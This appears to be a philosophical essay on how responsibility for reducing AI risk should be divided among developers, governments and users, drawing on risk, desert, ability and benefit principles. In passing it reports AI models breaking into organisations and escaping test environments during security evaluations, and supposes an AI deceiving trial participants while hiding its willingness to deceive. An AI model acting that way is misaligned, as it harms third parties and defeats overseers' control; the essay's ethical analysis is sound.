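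Whether AI development satisfies Hansson's rule depends on who gains from it. A translator might lose her work to AI, own no shares in any developer and face the same chance of catastrophe as the shareholders. She has a complaint even if AI makes the world richer overall, because the rule requires someone to justify exposing her in particular. Security tests exist to make models safer, and even the organisations that Claude broke into stand to gain from that. That benefit is a good reason to allow the tests, but it doesn't excuse leaving them connected to the internet.

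A developer that is justified in creating a risk still has some duty to reduce it. Hansson thinks that benefits can override people's right not to be exposed to risk without cancelling that right. For example, a driver is entitled to drive, but she has to keep her brakes in working order. Similarly, a company that is justified in releasing a model should keep reducing the risk wherever it can do so at reasonable cost.

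Compensation can sometimes make up for the risk that remains. Endörfer argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that banning very beneficial activities would sacrifice too much, and that requiring compensation for the harm they do is likely to be an important part of any compromise. Compensation suits a company whose deleted records someone can restore or pay for, but not a mass killing. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to risk damage greater than anyone could realistically repair. A developer that risks damage on that scale can't meet its duty by promising to pay later.

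### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

How much a developer owes depends on how much risk it creates, which one might measure in expected deaths. Suppose a company's new model would add 0.1 percentage point to the chance of an event that kills one million people. Releasing it would add 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths. The release would most likely kill nobody, but by this measure it is as bad as an activity certain to kill 1,000 people.

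The company replies that a rival has almost finished a similar model. If the company holds back, there is an 80% chance that the rival will create the same risk instead. Holding back would still leave 800 expected deaths, so the release adds only 200.

| Chance that the rival takes the company's place | Expected deaths if the company releases | Expected deaths if it holds back | Difference made by releasing |
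|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote a classic discussion of the replaceability excuse, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). The paper opens with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work if he refused.

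The company's excuse is weaker than it looks. Even on its own figures, the release adds 200 expected deaths. The calculation also assumes that the rival will release its model only if the company doesn't, but competing developers often release similar models anyway. If both models come out, the company's model adds almost the full 1,000 expected deaths, so the rival's plans don't excuse the release.

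The 80% figure also needs evidence, and the company has an interest in making it high. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours once emphasised replaceability when advising people on which jobs would do the most good. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), he gave it less weight, partly because when someone turns down a skilled job, it often goes unfilled for lack of a suitable substitute. A rival may likewise have no comparable model, or be unwilling to release one.

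One company's restraint may also change what others do. Course notes from Pomona College (2021) describe what Glover calls spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference actually makes some. For instance, a vote for a losing party seems pointless, but if its supporters stop voting, others may give up on it too. If the company's restraint makes the rival more cautious and lowers the chance of a replacement from 80% to 60%, then releasing makes a difference of 400 expected deaths instead of 200.

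Suppose, though, that each of two companies is certain to release if the other doesn't. Both can truthfully say that their release makes no difference. If that excused them, one of them would impose 1,000 expected deaths on the public and nobody would have a duty to do anything about it. The excuse fails for the same reason that a thief must return a bag even if another thief was about to take it. He owes the owner because of what he did, whatever would have happened otherwise.

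The comparison with the thief may not convince someone who cares only about consequences, but after the release, even the consequences no longer depend on the rival's plans. If the company's model is the one in use, a safeguard that halves its danger prevents 500 expected deaths, however likely the rival was to step in. The company can use the figure of 200 when deciding whether to release the model, but its duty to make a released model safer depends on the full 1,000.

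A company can also claim that its release prevents something worse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) links Glover's topic to a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Suppose the rival's model would be three times as dangerous. If the company held back, there would be 0.8 × 3,000 = 2,400 expected deaths, and releasing its model would prevent 1,400 of them.

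If those figures were right, they would be a serious reason to release. But Häggström has grounds for suspicion. He describes OpenAI as having grown partly out of distrust of Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. The companies cannot all be right that the technology is safest in their own hands. And a company that is safer than its rival still has a duty to reduce the 1,000 expected deaths that remain.

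### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Nobody can calculate the real risk from a new AI model. Häggström reports that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of AI causing a worst-case catastrophe at between 10 and 25%, and Häggström's own estimate is in double digits. Many people think the chance is far lower. People also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction to continue developing AI, partly because AI might protect people from other threats.

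This kind of disagreement affects how large the duty is more than who has it. In the invented example, a sceptic might put the added risk at 0.001 percentage point, or 10 expected deaths, and a pessimist might put it at 1 percentage point, or 10,000 expected deaths. They would disagree about how much the company should spend on safety but agree that it created the risk. Only someone who thinks the risk is negligible can deny that the company has any duty to reduce it.

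The company should also help to settle the question, because it holds much of the evidence. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 test records. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic urged other developers to run similar searches. Its own search had missed some records, which contained the fourth case, and it then widened the search to about 481 million records. Anthropic had received no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its checks before release.

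Häggström would require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before releasing a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less controversial example of the same approach. If engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with an engine that fails.

Engineers know how to clear an engine for flight, but Häggström himself says that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. If he is right, strictly requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. It would be more workable to require developers to look for the dangers they have reason to suspect, use the available safeguards, and provide stronger evidence where more lives are at stake.

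Critics object that this would still make companies pay for speculation. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists some forecasts that went wrong, such as the prediction that social media would inevitably trap people in echo chambers. It still defends acting early when a technology is advancing quickly, may reach the public soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. Successful prevention can also make the original risk look exaggerated. The essay's best example is biased algorithms, which have done less damage than the early warnings might have led people to fear, largely because researchers gave those warnings and proposed remedies.

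Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, expected deaths would be an incomplete guide. Hansson compares a seat belt rule that leads to 300 road deaths a year with one that leads to 400. Accidents are so common that chance variations average out, and the first rule will reliably save about a hundred people each year. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people has 1,000 expected deaths, but it happens once or not at all, so there is nothing to average. It is reasonable to take more care over such a disaster than that figure would suggest.

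Risks also add up from one model to the next. Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even if each release carried only a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred releases would be almost 10%. A developer therefore has to count the risk from all its models, including those it plans to release later.

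### The cost of caution

Reducing a risk can deprive people of something valuable. Suppose the model in the example would also help doctors save 3,000 lives a year, and that six more months of safety work would halve its danger. The delay would prevent 500 expected deaths, but doctors would save 1,500 fewer lives, so on those figures alone the company should not wait.

The likelihood that a rival would replace the company does not improve the ratio of benefit to harm. If the rival would probably create the same danger, it would probably also provide the same medical help. Over the first year, an 80% chance of replacement reduces the expected deaths added by the release from 1,000 to 200, and the additional lives saved from 3,000 to 600. The benefit is still three times the harm, so a company that discounts only the deaths overstates the case for release.

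The figures also don't show who gains and who is at risk. If the medical help reaches only rich countries while everyone faces the disaster, people elsewhere can object under Hansson's rule, whatever the total. A company can also reduce a risk without delay, for example by isolating a security test from the internet or hiring more people to check it. These measures take no medical help away from patients. They cost the company money, but the public never agreed to face a risk to save the company that expense.

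## Can an actor deserve a duty before any harm has happened?

Under the risk-based principle, a company that endangers people owes them an effort to reduce the danger, even if it is not to blame. Some people make a stronger claim, that AI developers deserve the job of making AI safe because they chose to build it. Persson and Hedlund develop a version of this desert-based principle.

### Who deserves what, and why

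A claim about desert normally has three parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* writes as "S deserves M in virtue of B". S is whoever deserves something, M is what they deserve, and B is the desert basis, the fact about S that makes M fitting. Joel Feinberg, who coined the term "desert base", had in mind cases like a student who deserves a high grade for writing a good paper, or the victim of an industrial accident who may deserve compensation from a negligent employer. *Desert is a dyadic relation* argues that B is the ground of the relation and not one of its parts, but even on that view, anyone who says that a company deserves a duty has to explain what the company did to deserve it.

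Not every fact about an actor can make it deserve a duty. It might be true of an innocent man that punishing him would be useful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* reports general agreement that this doesn't make him deserve punishment. Similarly, a rich company doesn't deserve the cost of safety work merely because making it pay would be useful. Philosophers also separate desert from entitlement, which depends on the rules of an institution. A vicious grandson may be legally entitled to a fortune he doesn't deserve, and a law may impose a duty on a company that has done nothing to deserve it.

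The encyclopedia lists "onerous obligations" among the bad things people can deserve, along with fines and contempt, so on its account people can deserve duties. Companies can apparently deserve things too. In 1984 a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. McLeod holds in *On being deserving* (1995) that the chemical company Union Carbide could deserve to be sued for billions of dollars over the leak even if none of its employees did. Someone who shares Ludwig's view of groups would reinterpret this as a claim about what the company's members deserve.

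Someone usually has to give out a grade or a fine, but moral duties exist without anyone assigning them. A thief must return a stolen bag even if nobody tells him to. The desert-based principle is easiest to understand when someone does assign duties, such as a legislature deciding who must pay for testing AI models. If a company deserves to pay, it has no grounds for complaint when the legislature requires it to.

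### Guilt and merit without a harm

What someone deserves usually depends on what they have already done, while a duty to prevent harm concerns what might happen later. Someone who has caused harm can be given the task of repairing it, but most of the harm from AI hasn't happened. If a developer could deserve a duty only because of harm already done, it would deserve no duty regarding a catastrophe until the catastrophe was over.

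Persson and Hedlund solve this problem by redefining guilt and merit. In their sense, an actor is guilty if it has created or is creating risks of future harm, and it has merit if it has created or is creating the potential for future benefits. Either can make it deserve more responsibility for how AI develops. Actors that develop AI or put it to use create more risks and more possible benefits than those that do neither. On this view, companies and governments therefore have more responsibility than most individuals, and people who work with AI have more than other people, at least in their jobs. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether an AI engineer also has a greater duty when she shops or votes.

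They admit that their conclusion is familiar, because the actors who create the risks also tend to control the technology, and other writers had already based responsibility on control. Their new claim is that desert can support the same conclusion before any harm occurs.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. A criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals creates far more risk than a government office that uses AI to sort its post, so he deserves more responsibility. "Guilt" is also an odd word for creating a risk. A surgeon creates a risk every time she operates, and nobody calls her guilty if the operation is worth it. Persson and Hedlund don't settle whether guilt in their sense includes being at fault, and the answer makes a large difference to their argument.

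### Does the basis have to lie in the past?

Most philosophers who write about desert think people deserve things only for what they have already done or are. On that view, a company can't deserve anything for a dangerous model it will build next year.

The philosopher Fred Feldman rejected this restriction, using two examples that McLeod retells. In one, a soldier volunteers for a dangerous mission, and his commanders honour him before he leaves. Feldman thought the soldier deserved the honour for what he was about to do. In the other, a charity sends terminally ill children to Disneyland, and many people feel that the children deserve the trip because of what they will suffer. If Feldman is right, a company could deserve a duty because of a risk it is going to create.

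His opponents can base both claims on present facts, since the soldier has already volunteered and the children are already ill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also doubt, on metaphysical grounds, that something that doesn't yet exist could make a person deserving now. One way to test the soldier example is to imagine two volunteers, one of whom will run away at the last minute. If both deserve a medal the night before, they deserve it for volunteering. But many people would say afterwards that the one who ran never deserved his, which suggests that carrying out the mission mattered even the night before.

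Even if Feldman's examples succeed, they concern good things, and people are much less willing to impose bad things in advance. Schmidtz (2008) argues in *How to Deserve* that a new employee can come to deserve her job by working hard after she gets it. He refuses to extend this to punishment, because a court can't justify jailing an innocent man by saying that prison will turn him into someone who belongs there. Few people would want courts to adopt the opposite view, held by the philosopher Christopher New, that there would be no moral reason against punishing someone before her crime if we could be sure she would commit it.

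A safety duty is a burden, but it need not be a punishment. That distinction helps Persson and Hedlund, who need Feldman's argument to apply to burdens, where it might seem weakest. Fining a company today for a model it will release next year would be unjust, because the company could still change its plans. But requiring it to plan its safety tests is no more unjust than expecting a driver to check her brakes before she sets off.

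Most of Persson and Hedlund's argument doesn't depend on Feldman's, which matters only for models that a company has not yet begun to build. A company that has trained a model with weak safeguards and put it on sale has already created a risk, even though any harm is still in the future. McLeod describes a man who ignores a reliable warning and drives his truck onto thin ice to go fishing. The truck sinks while he is some yards away, and McLeod says that, other things being equal, he deserves the loss for his recklessness. The man had already been reckless before the ice broke, so taking a risk seems able to serve as a desert basis whatever happens later.

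### Companies that did not know

The fisherman had been careless with a warning. If nobody could have known about the ice, he would just have been unlucky. Many philosophers think that, in general, people can deserve something only because of facts they are responsible for. For instance, a court doesn't punish someone who was insane when he committed a crime.

Feldman also denied that desert requires responsibility. Restaurant customers who fall ill from spoiled food deserve compensation, although they did nothing to cause their illness. Smilansky (1996), in *The connection between responsibility and desert*, defends responsibility as a condition of desert even in cases like this. This dispute matters little for AI, because the customers deserve something good for having suffered, and their case gives no reason to think that anyone can deserve a burden for something that was not their doing.

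If guilt does require fault, one defence for an AI company is that releasing its model was justified, as the surgeon's operation was. Some releases surely are. In those cases, Persson and Hedlund would have trouble explaining why the company must keep reducing the model's risk, because it did nothing wrong.

The other defence is ignorance. The largest developers can't use its simplest form, which is that they never considered that AI might be extremely dangerous. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it.

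Leaders who know that AI can be dangerous can still say that they didn't know about a particular danger. Anthropic's leaders knew that AI models could be dangerous, but they couldn't infer from this that some of the company's security tests had an open internet connection. But general knowledge weakens the excuse. A landlord who knows that faulty boilers can kill people can't excuse a death in his building by saying that he never had the boiler inspected. Likewise, someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction has a strong reason to find out what his own company's models can do.

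A company's duty depends on what a company in its position could have found out with reasonable effort. The signatures on the statement are good evidence of what three people believed, but a rival whose chief executive kept quiet could have found out just as much, so its duty is no smaller. If signing increased a company's duty, other executives would learn to say nothing about risk. A small shop that puts a chatbot on its website could have found out far less, so ignorance is a better excuse for the shop, as it is for a subscriber. That supports Persson and Hedlund's conclusion.

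Some people who help to create a risk are fully excused. Suppose that in 2012 a researcher published a better way to train neural networks, with no reason to expect that companies would use it to build dangerous models. She was not at fault. By 2026 she knows what her method made possible. If she also understands a flaw in models that use it and could warn their developers with a short email, she surely ought to send one. Her excuse for publishing the method would not excuse her for keeping the flaw to herself. Yet if guilt requires fault, her duty to send the email cannot follow from guilt, because she has none.

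### Two reckless companies and one disaster

Suppose two companies run the same badly sealed security test, and only one company's model wipes a hospital's records. Most people would blame that company more, although both were equally reckless. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where something outside an actor's control changes how much praise or blame the actor seems to deserve.

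Luck of this kind is a serious problem for anyone who bases desert on harm. Persson and Hedlund avoid it by basing desert on risk. Both companies created the same risk, so they deserve the same duty to prevent it from recurring.

Weil, a law professor, proposes something similar for the courts. He worries about disasters too large for any company to pay for afterwards. Suppose a drug company lets an AI system run a clinical trial, and the system tricks people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would have the court treat this as a near miss, because a more cunning system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do far more damage. The drug company or the developer would pay for both the injuries and the risk of the larger disaster. If about 1,000 such cases occurred for every catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a court could add a thousandth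 of that cost, or $1 billion, to the damages in each case.

Companies would then pay for risk even if the worst never happened. But a reckless company would still pay nothing if, by luck, its system injured nobody, and Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare. A moral duty to reduce risk doesn't have this limitation, because it applies before anyone has been injured.

Luck can also affect the size of the risk. Suppose two companies skip the same safety tests, but one company's model turns out, by chance, to be much better at designing weapons. That model adds 1,000 expected deaths, and the other adds 10. The companies deserve equal duties if luck should make no difference to what anyone deserves, but the company with the more dangerous model deserves a duty a hundred times as large if what each deserves is proportional to the risk it created.

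Removing luck from blame altogether has strange consequences. *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* argues that New's case for punishing people before their crimes makes sense only to someone who rejects moral luck. It says such a person should go further than New and allow punishment before anyone has formed a bad intention, since a bad character would be enough for blame. The same reasoning would treat a company that releases a dangerous AI model like one that has no model to test because it couldn't afford the chips, but would gladly have released one, since the two may have equally bad characters.

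Schmidtz takes a more moderate view of luck. He argues that everybody owes something to luck and can still deserve things, unless they were "merely lucky" and contributed nothing of their own. The company with the more dangerous model had bad luck, but it also chose to skip the tests. One can therefore hold that the two companies are equally to blame, but that the one with the more dangerous model has more to do because there is more danger to remove. This result is sensible, but it follows more simply from the risk-based principle.

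### The careful company and the careless one

In Persson and Hedlund's scheme, a company deserves more responsibility if it endangers the public, and also if it might cure diseases. This is unusual because people normally expect good conduct to earn something good and bad conduct to earn something bad.

Persson and Hedlund don't explain how to combine guilt with merit. Suppose a careful company's model adds 1,000 expected deaths and will probably save 5,000 lives, while a careless company's model adds 4,000 expected deaths and will probably save 2,000. One could add each company's two figures or subtract one from the other.

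| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths (guilt) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected lives saved (merit) | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Guilt plus merit | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Guilt minus merit | −4,000 | 2,000 |

Adding them gives the two companies the same responsibility, though one is four times as dangerous. Subtracting them distinguishes the companies, but then the careful one owes nothing, and people exposed to its model have no claim on it as long as it helps enough others. Subtraction also contradicts Persson and Hedlund's view that merit increases responsibility. Other theories of desert face a similar difficulty. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Desert* (2002), calls it "pretty mysterious" how to weigh one desert basis against another, such as a worker's effort against what she produces.

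Persson and Hedlund make a point that supports a better answer. They stress that responsibility is partly a burden and partly something people want, since it can be an honour and it brings influence. A careless company might therefore deserve the burden, and a careful one the honour. For example, a government could make the careless company pay for outside inspectors and invite the careful one to help write the testing standard. It may still be unwise to give any powerful company that much influence.

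This answer fits the three-part structure of desert, because an actor now deserves different things on different bases. But merit then plays no part in deciding who owes the effort and cost of reducing AI risks, so the argument has to rest on guilt alone. A company that invents a cancer treatment may deserve praise, profit or a seat on a committee, but it is hard to see why it should also deserve to pay more for preventing disasters, unless the treatment is itself dangerous.

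Persson and Hedlund wanted to know how much responsibility individuals should bear compared with companies and governments, not to rank developers. Their comparison puts careful and careless companies in the same group. A regulator who has to divide the cost of testing between two such companies would need a more precise principle.

### Does desert add anything to risk?

When merit is set aside and guilt means only that an actor has created a risk, Persson and Hedlund's argument is very close to the risk-based principle. The same actors have the same duties whether we say that risk creators deserve the duty to reduce the risk or that they owe it. Desert would change who has which duties only if it also depended on fault.

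In one hypothetical case, a large developer runs every test that experts recommend and releases a powerful model. A month later, its staff discover a weakness that nobody could have found earlier, and it adds 1,000 expected deaths. In another, a small developer ignores its own engineers and releases a much weaker model that adds 10 expected deaths, 9 of which a cheap repair before release would have prevented. Under the risk-based principle, the large developer owes a hundred times as much effort as the small one. If desert depends on fault, only the small developer deserves a burden.

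The risk-based principle is the better guide to who should make the repairs. It would be absurd for the large developer to leave a deadly weakness alone because it wasn't to blame for it. Strict liability already makes people pay for some harms that weren't their fault, such as when their dynamite throws rubble into a passer-by, and Weil wants courts to apply it to the most advanced AI. He is concerned with compensating for injuries rather than preventing them, but if a careful actor can owe money after an accident, it is reasonable that the actor should also owe some effort beforehand.

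In the other case, two companies contribute equally to a risk and differ only in fault. Criminals find they can combine the companies' models in an attack that neither model makes possible alone. A $10 million safeguard in either model would stop the attack. One company could not have foreseen the problem, but the other had read a detailed warning about it and released its model anyway. Because the attack depends equally on both models, the risk-based principle suggests that each company pay $5 million. Most people would probably think it fairer for the company that ignored the warning to pay more, perhaps the full $10 million.

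Desert matters here because the innocent company has a complaint that the size of the risk doesn't explain, but that complaint is about who should pay. If the careless company refuses to pay or goes bankrupt, the innocent one should install the safeguard and try to recover the cost later, rather than leave the public exposed while it waits for the money. Fault is therefore a good reason to adjust how companies share a cost, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone has to act.

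Under both principles, a developer usually bears more responsibility than an ordinary subscriber, because it creates more risk and has fewer excuses. The principles are harder to apply to governments. Persson and Hedlund group governments with companies, which is reasonable for a government that uses AI to pick out suspects or funds AI weapons development. A government that subsidises developers might also share responsibility for the risk they create. But a small country with no AI industry has created almost none of the danger that AI-assisted hackers pose to its hospitals, and it is not at fault for the models the hackers use. Its government still has a duty to protect those hospitals, so that duty must come from something other than desert or the creation of risk.

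## Do ability, effectiveness and benefit also point to firms and governments?

The government of a country with no AI industry can order its hospitals to keep offline copies of their records and pay for the staff to do it. Patients can't do either. Most people would think this is why the government has to protect them. If so, its duty comes from what it can do, whether or not it helped create the danger.

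### From "can" to "ought"

Nearly all philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do something they can't do. For example, a subscriber has no duty to repair a flaw in an AI model that she can't alter. Persson and Hedlund treat this principle as a limit on every other ground for responsibility, so even a strong case for giving someone a task doesn't create a duty if she lacks the means to do it.

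This limit excludes some actors but doesn't determine which of the rest should bear the duty. For example, a developer, a regulator and a university laboratory may all be able to test the same model. The ability principle goes further and gives more of the duty to those with more knowledge, money or power. Persson and Hedlund add that knowledge of ethics or politics may be as important as technical skill.

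Persson and Hedlund also consider the reverse principle, "can implies ought". They think that when people already agree that someone must do a task, and the only question is who, anyone able to help should do so to the extent of their abilities. The principle is false as a general rule, since a company that can build a dangerous model has no duty to build it. Even in the narrower case, they attach a condition about how much helping may demand, because otherwise the most able might carry an unreasonably large share of the burden and gain an unreasonable amount of influence.

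The ability principle only determines who should do a task once people have agreed on it. *Compensation Duties* (Mintz-Woo, 2023), a survey of climate principles, describes the objection that rich countries might do more good by fighting global poverty than by paying for climate damage. A government could similarly decide to spend its AI safety budget on preventing malaria, and the ability principle can't show that this would be wrong. A developer can't justify neglecting the risks of its own models this way. It owes the people it endangers an effort to reduce the danger, just as a driver with worn brakes may not give the repair money to charity instead of fixing them.

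### Skill, cost and the fear of punishing competence

The Oxford political theorist David Miller argued in 2001 that "capacity" combines how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden them, and that the two can favour different people. When a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach seems to have the greatest duty to help, but he may also be frightened. If he is only slightly stronger than the next person but would suffer much more, it isn't obvious that he should be the one to go.

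Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, replies that cost has nothing to do with capacity. Suppose two people are equally likely to save the child, but one is wearing a swimsuit and the other is wearing work clothes that the water will ruin. Ballivian thinks they have the same capacity and equally strong duties.

Ruined clothes don't affect a rescuer's ability to swim, but they matter too little beside a child's life for the example to show that cost never affects who should act. Suppose a university team has a 95% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, and the developer's own staff have a 90% chance. The test would cost either group $2 million, which is the team's entire annual budget but a small expense for the developer. If only skill mattered, the team would have to close its other projects and run the test.

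The sensible solution is for the developer to pay the team to do the work, since money is easier to transfer than skill. Unlike swimmers, companies planning a safety test usually have time to arrange this.

Persson and Hedlund don't specify how much cost would be unreasonable. For climate policy, Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, proposes that all countries able to lift their people out of poverty should bear the same cost per person. This measure can't be used to compare a company with a state, because a company has no population to spread the cost over.

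Some critics complain that the ability principle punishes people for being competent. Persson and Hedlund grant that this has some intuitive force, but reply that responsibility also brings influence. That reply doesn't help a company that only has to pay, because it gains no influence. A simpler reply is that expecting a swimmer to save a drowning child doesn't punish her for having learned to swim.

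More worryingly, the principle gives people a reason to stay incompetent. A developer might avoid hiring anyone who understands biological weapons, so that nobody could expect it to check whether its models help people make them.

Persson and Hedlund observe that ability can change. They argue that if there are independent reasons for an actor to have a duty, it may also have a duty to acquire the ability, and others may have to help. The developer has such a reason because it creates the risk, so it must hire the experts it needs.

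This argument doesn't give everyone an equal duty, because gaining an ability is far harder for some actors than for others. A government can hire people who already know how to test models, but a subscriber would need years of study to learn how, and even then the developer wouldn't let her inspect its systems.

### Helping with a danger someone else created

The ability principle also ignores how a danger arose and how those able to reduce it gained that ability. Suppose two companies each have $10 billion. One earned its money by selling powerful AI models, and the other by selling software that blocks AI-assisted attacks. If ability is measured by wealth alone, they owe the same amount. Mintz-Woo describes a similar complaint from climate ethics, where some rich countries have done much more than others to limit the damage.

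Hedlund discusses this problem in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, in connection with the closely related position principle, which holds that an agent in a position to prevent harm has a duty to do so, whatever its connection to the cause. The argument for this duty is that the danger is serious and urgent, but Hedlund worries that the duty may seem illegitimate to an actor that had no part in creating the danger.

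Hedlund offers two replies. The first is that powerful actors often do contribute to the harm, because they take part in social structures that make it possible. A company that sells chips to AI developers is one example. But this reply doesn't apply to an actor that made no contribution. The second reply, from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, appeals to solidarity, which can explain why even an uninvolved company should care about the victims. The company's position can then explain why it should be the one to act.

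In a 2020 policy paper, the European Commission proposed giving each duty regarding high-risk AI to whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. For example, it said that developers are best placed while they are developing a system. Hedlund's worry hardly applies to those developers, because they are also creating the risk.

Suppose criminals have copied a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can no longer change it. A firm that makes hospital software could block their attacks with a $1 million update. The firm had nothing to do with the model, but it should still release the update because no one else can protect the hospitals in time. It could then fairly ask the developer or the taxpayer to repay the $1 million.

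### Making it easier for others to act

The effectiveness principle places duties where they will best achieve the aim. Persson and Hedlund point out that people value effectiveness only as a means, but that it helps with almost any aim. The principle usually, but not always, favours the most able actor. For example, a developer's staff may know best how to test their model, but they also want it to pass. Outside inspectors with slightly less expertise may produce results that the public has more reason to trust.

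Writing about environmental problems in 2009, the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist gave another reason to assign more responsibility to institutions. She criticised blaming individuals for choices that harm the environment. In her view, individuals do have forward-looking responsibility, but it should depend more on their capacity and resources than on what they caused. She argued that governments and corporations should have a great share of the responsibility, because this makes it more likely that people will have opportunities to live in environmentally friendly ways. For instance, a commuter may need a bus service before she can leave her car at home.

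The same reasoning applies to a subscriber who wants to buy from the most careful AI developer. She can't compare developers if each publishes the results of different tests, or publishes nothing. A regulator that makes them all publish the results of the same tests lets millions of customers make that comparison. The regulator should act first here because what customers can do depends on it. The rule could still achieve little if customers ignore the results or the tests miss the worst dangers.

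Institutions can also coordinate people. Miller argues that if the duty to prevent climate change belongs to humanity as a whole, everyone can leave it to someone else. Individual emissions targets wouldn't help much, because everyone would have an incentive to exceed theirs and nobody could stop them. He therefore assigns the costs to states, which then decide how to share them among their citizens.

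An AI developer can face the same difficulty as a person with an emissions target. It may be able to slow down but fear that its rivals won't. A government can bind every developer in its territory with one law, but not developers abroad. Even so, Miller doesn't think global problems require a world government. He expects states to keep to an agreement if its terms are fair and they can see that others are complying.

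Fairness therefore matters even to someone who cares only about results. Persson and Hedlund similarly warn that a distribution of responsibility won't work, however effective it looks in theory, if the people it affects find it grossly unfair.

### Charging those who gain

Under the benefit principle, which climate ethicists call "beneficiary pays", those who gain from a risky activity should bear the cost of its dangers. In *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, Duus-Otterström (2024) defends a version of it with a story about three café owners. To help Clare, Andrew spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave's café does equally well, but only because lightning has made the tree outside it unusually beautiful.

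Clare did nothing wrong and learns of the rumour only later. Duus-Otterström still thinks Clare has a reason to compensate Betty that Dave doesn't have, because Andrew's immoral plan succeeds if Clare keeps the money.

This version of the principle applies only when someone has done something wrong. If a developer recklessly releases a dangerous model, its shareholders are like Clare. If the release was justified, they are more like Dave, and the café story gives no reason to charge them.

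Miller has a broader argument that doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. He holds that people who inherit the benefits of their nation's economic development, and claim a right to enjoy them, should also be responsible for the associated costs. By the same reasoning, shareholders who claim a developer's profits shouldn't leave all the costs of its safety work to the public.

Even past benefits are hard to measure. Mintz-Woo points out that a company's profits reach its shareholders and its cleaners, who then spend them in shops, so shopkeepers benefit too. If everyone who benefits has to pay, the principle may apply to almost everybody. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, describes a similar "disentanglement problem", in which it is nearly impossible to tell how much any one actor has contributed to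 or gained from the world economy. Iwaki thinks it may be much easier to find out what each actor is able to do.

Hedlund adds that future benefits are even harder to estimate than past ones, and most of the gains from AI may still be to come. Miller considers a case in which two groups cross a ravine on a fallen tree, which begins to weaken when one group starts using it more. If the tree would have lasted indefinitely without the extra use, Miller thinks the groups might share the cost of a new bridge according to how much each expects to benefit from it.

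That is reasonable for a bridge, because both groups know roughly how often they will cross. Suppose instead that a developer, the state where it is based and its customers have to split the cost of a $90 million safety programme in proportion to their expected gains from AI. One forecaster expects the developer to keep its prices high, while another expects competition to force prices down, so that customers keep most of the gains.

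| | Gain if prices stay high | Share of the cost | Gain if prices fall | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $60 billion | $60 million | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Host state | $20 billion | $20 million | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Customers | $10 billion | $10 million | $60 billion | $60 million |

The developer's share is larger than its customers' under one forecast and smaller under the other. The developer also has a reason to give its investors the first forecast and the regulator the second.

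A government could avoid having to forecast gains by taxing them as they arrive. But the money might come too late to prevent the danger, so someone would have to pay for the safety programme in advance. Only an actor that already has money could do that, so the benefit principle is not enough without the ability principle.

Charging everyone who gains can also discourage useful work. A firm that sells protection against AI-assisted hackers earns more as the hackers improve. Mintz-Woo warns that taking such gains away from companies that help people cope with climate change would remove the companies' reason to help. *Compensation Duties* also covers the objection that some people can't avoid benefiting. For example, a patient whose hospital uses AI to read her scans may have had no choice about it.

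*Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) rejects the principle, both for climate change and in general. That seems to go too far, because if two companies have created the same risk and only one has profited, it seems fair for that one to pay more. Benefit is a more convincing basis for dividing costs among actors who already have some other connection to the danger than for charging everyone who has gained.

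### David Miller's pluralism

Miller uses several principles to assign what he calls remedial responsibility, a special duty to put a bad situation right. He starts from the judgement that leaving people in that situation would be morally unacceptable, then asks which actors are connected to them. An actor may have caused the problem, be morally at fault for it, have benefited from it, be able to help, or belong to the same community as the victims.

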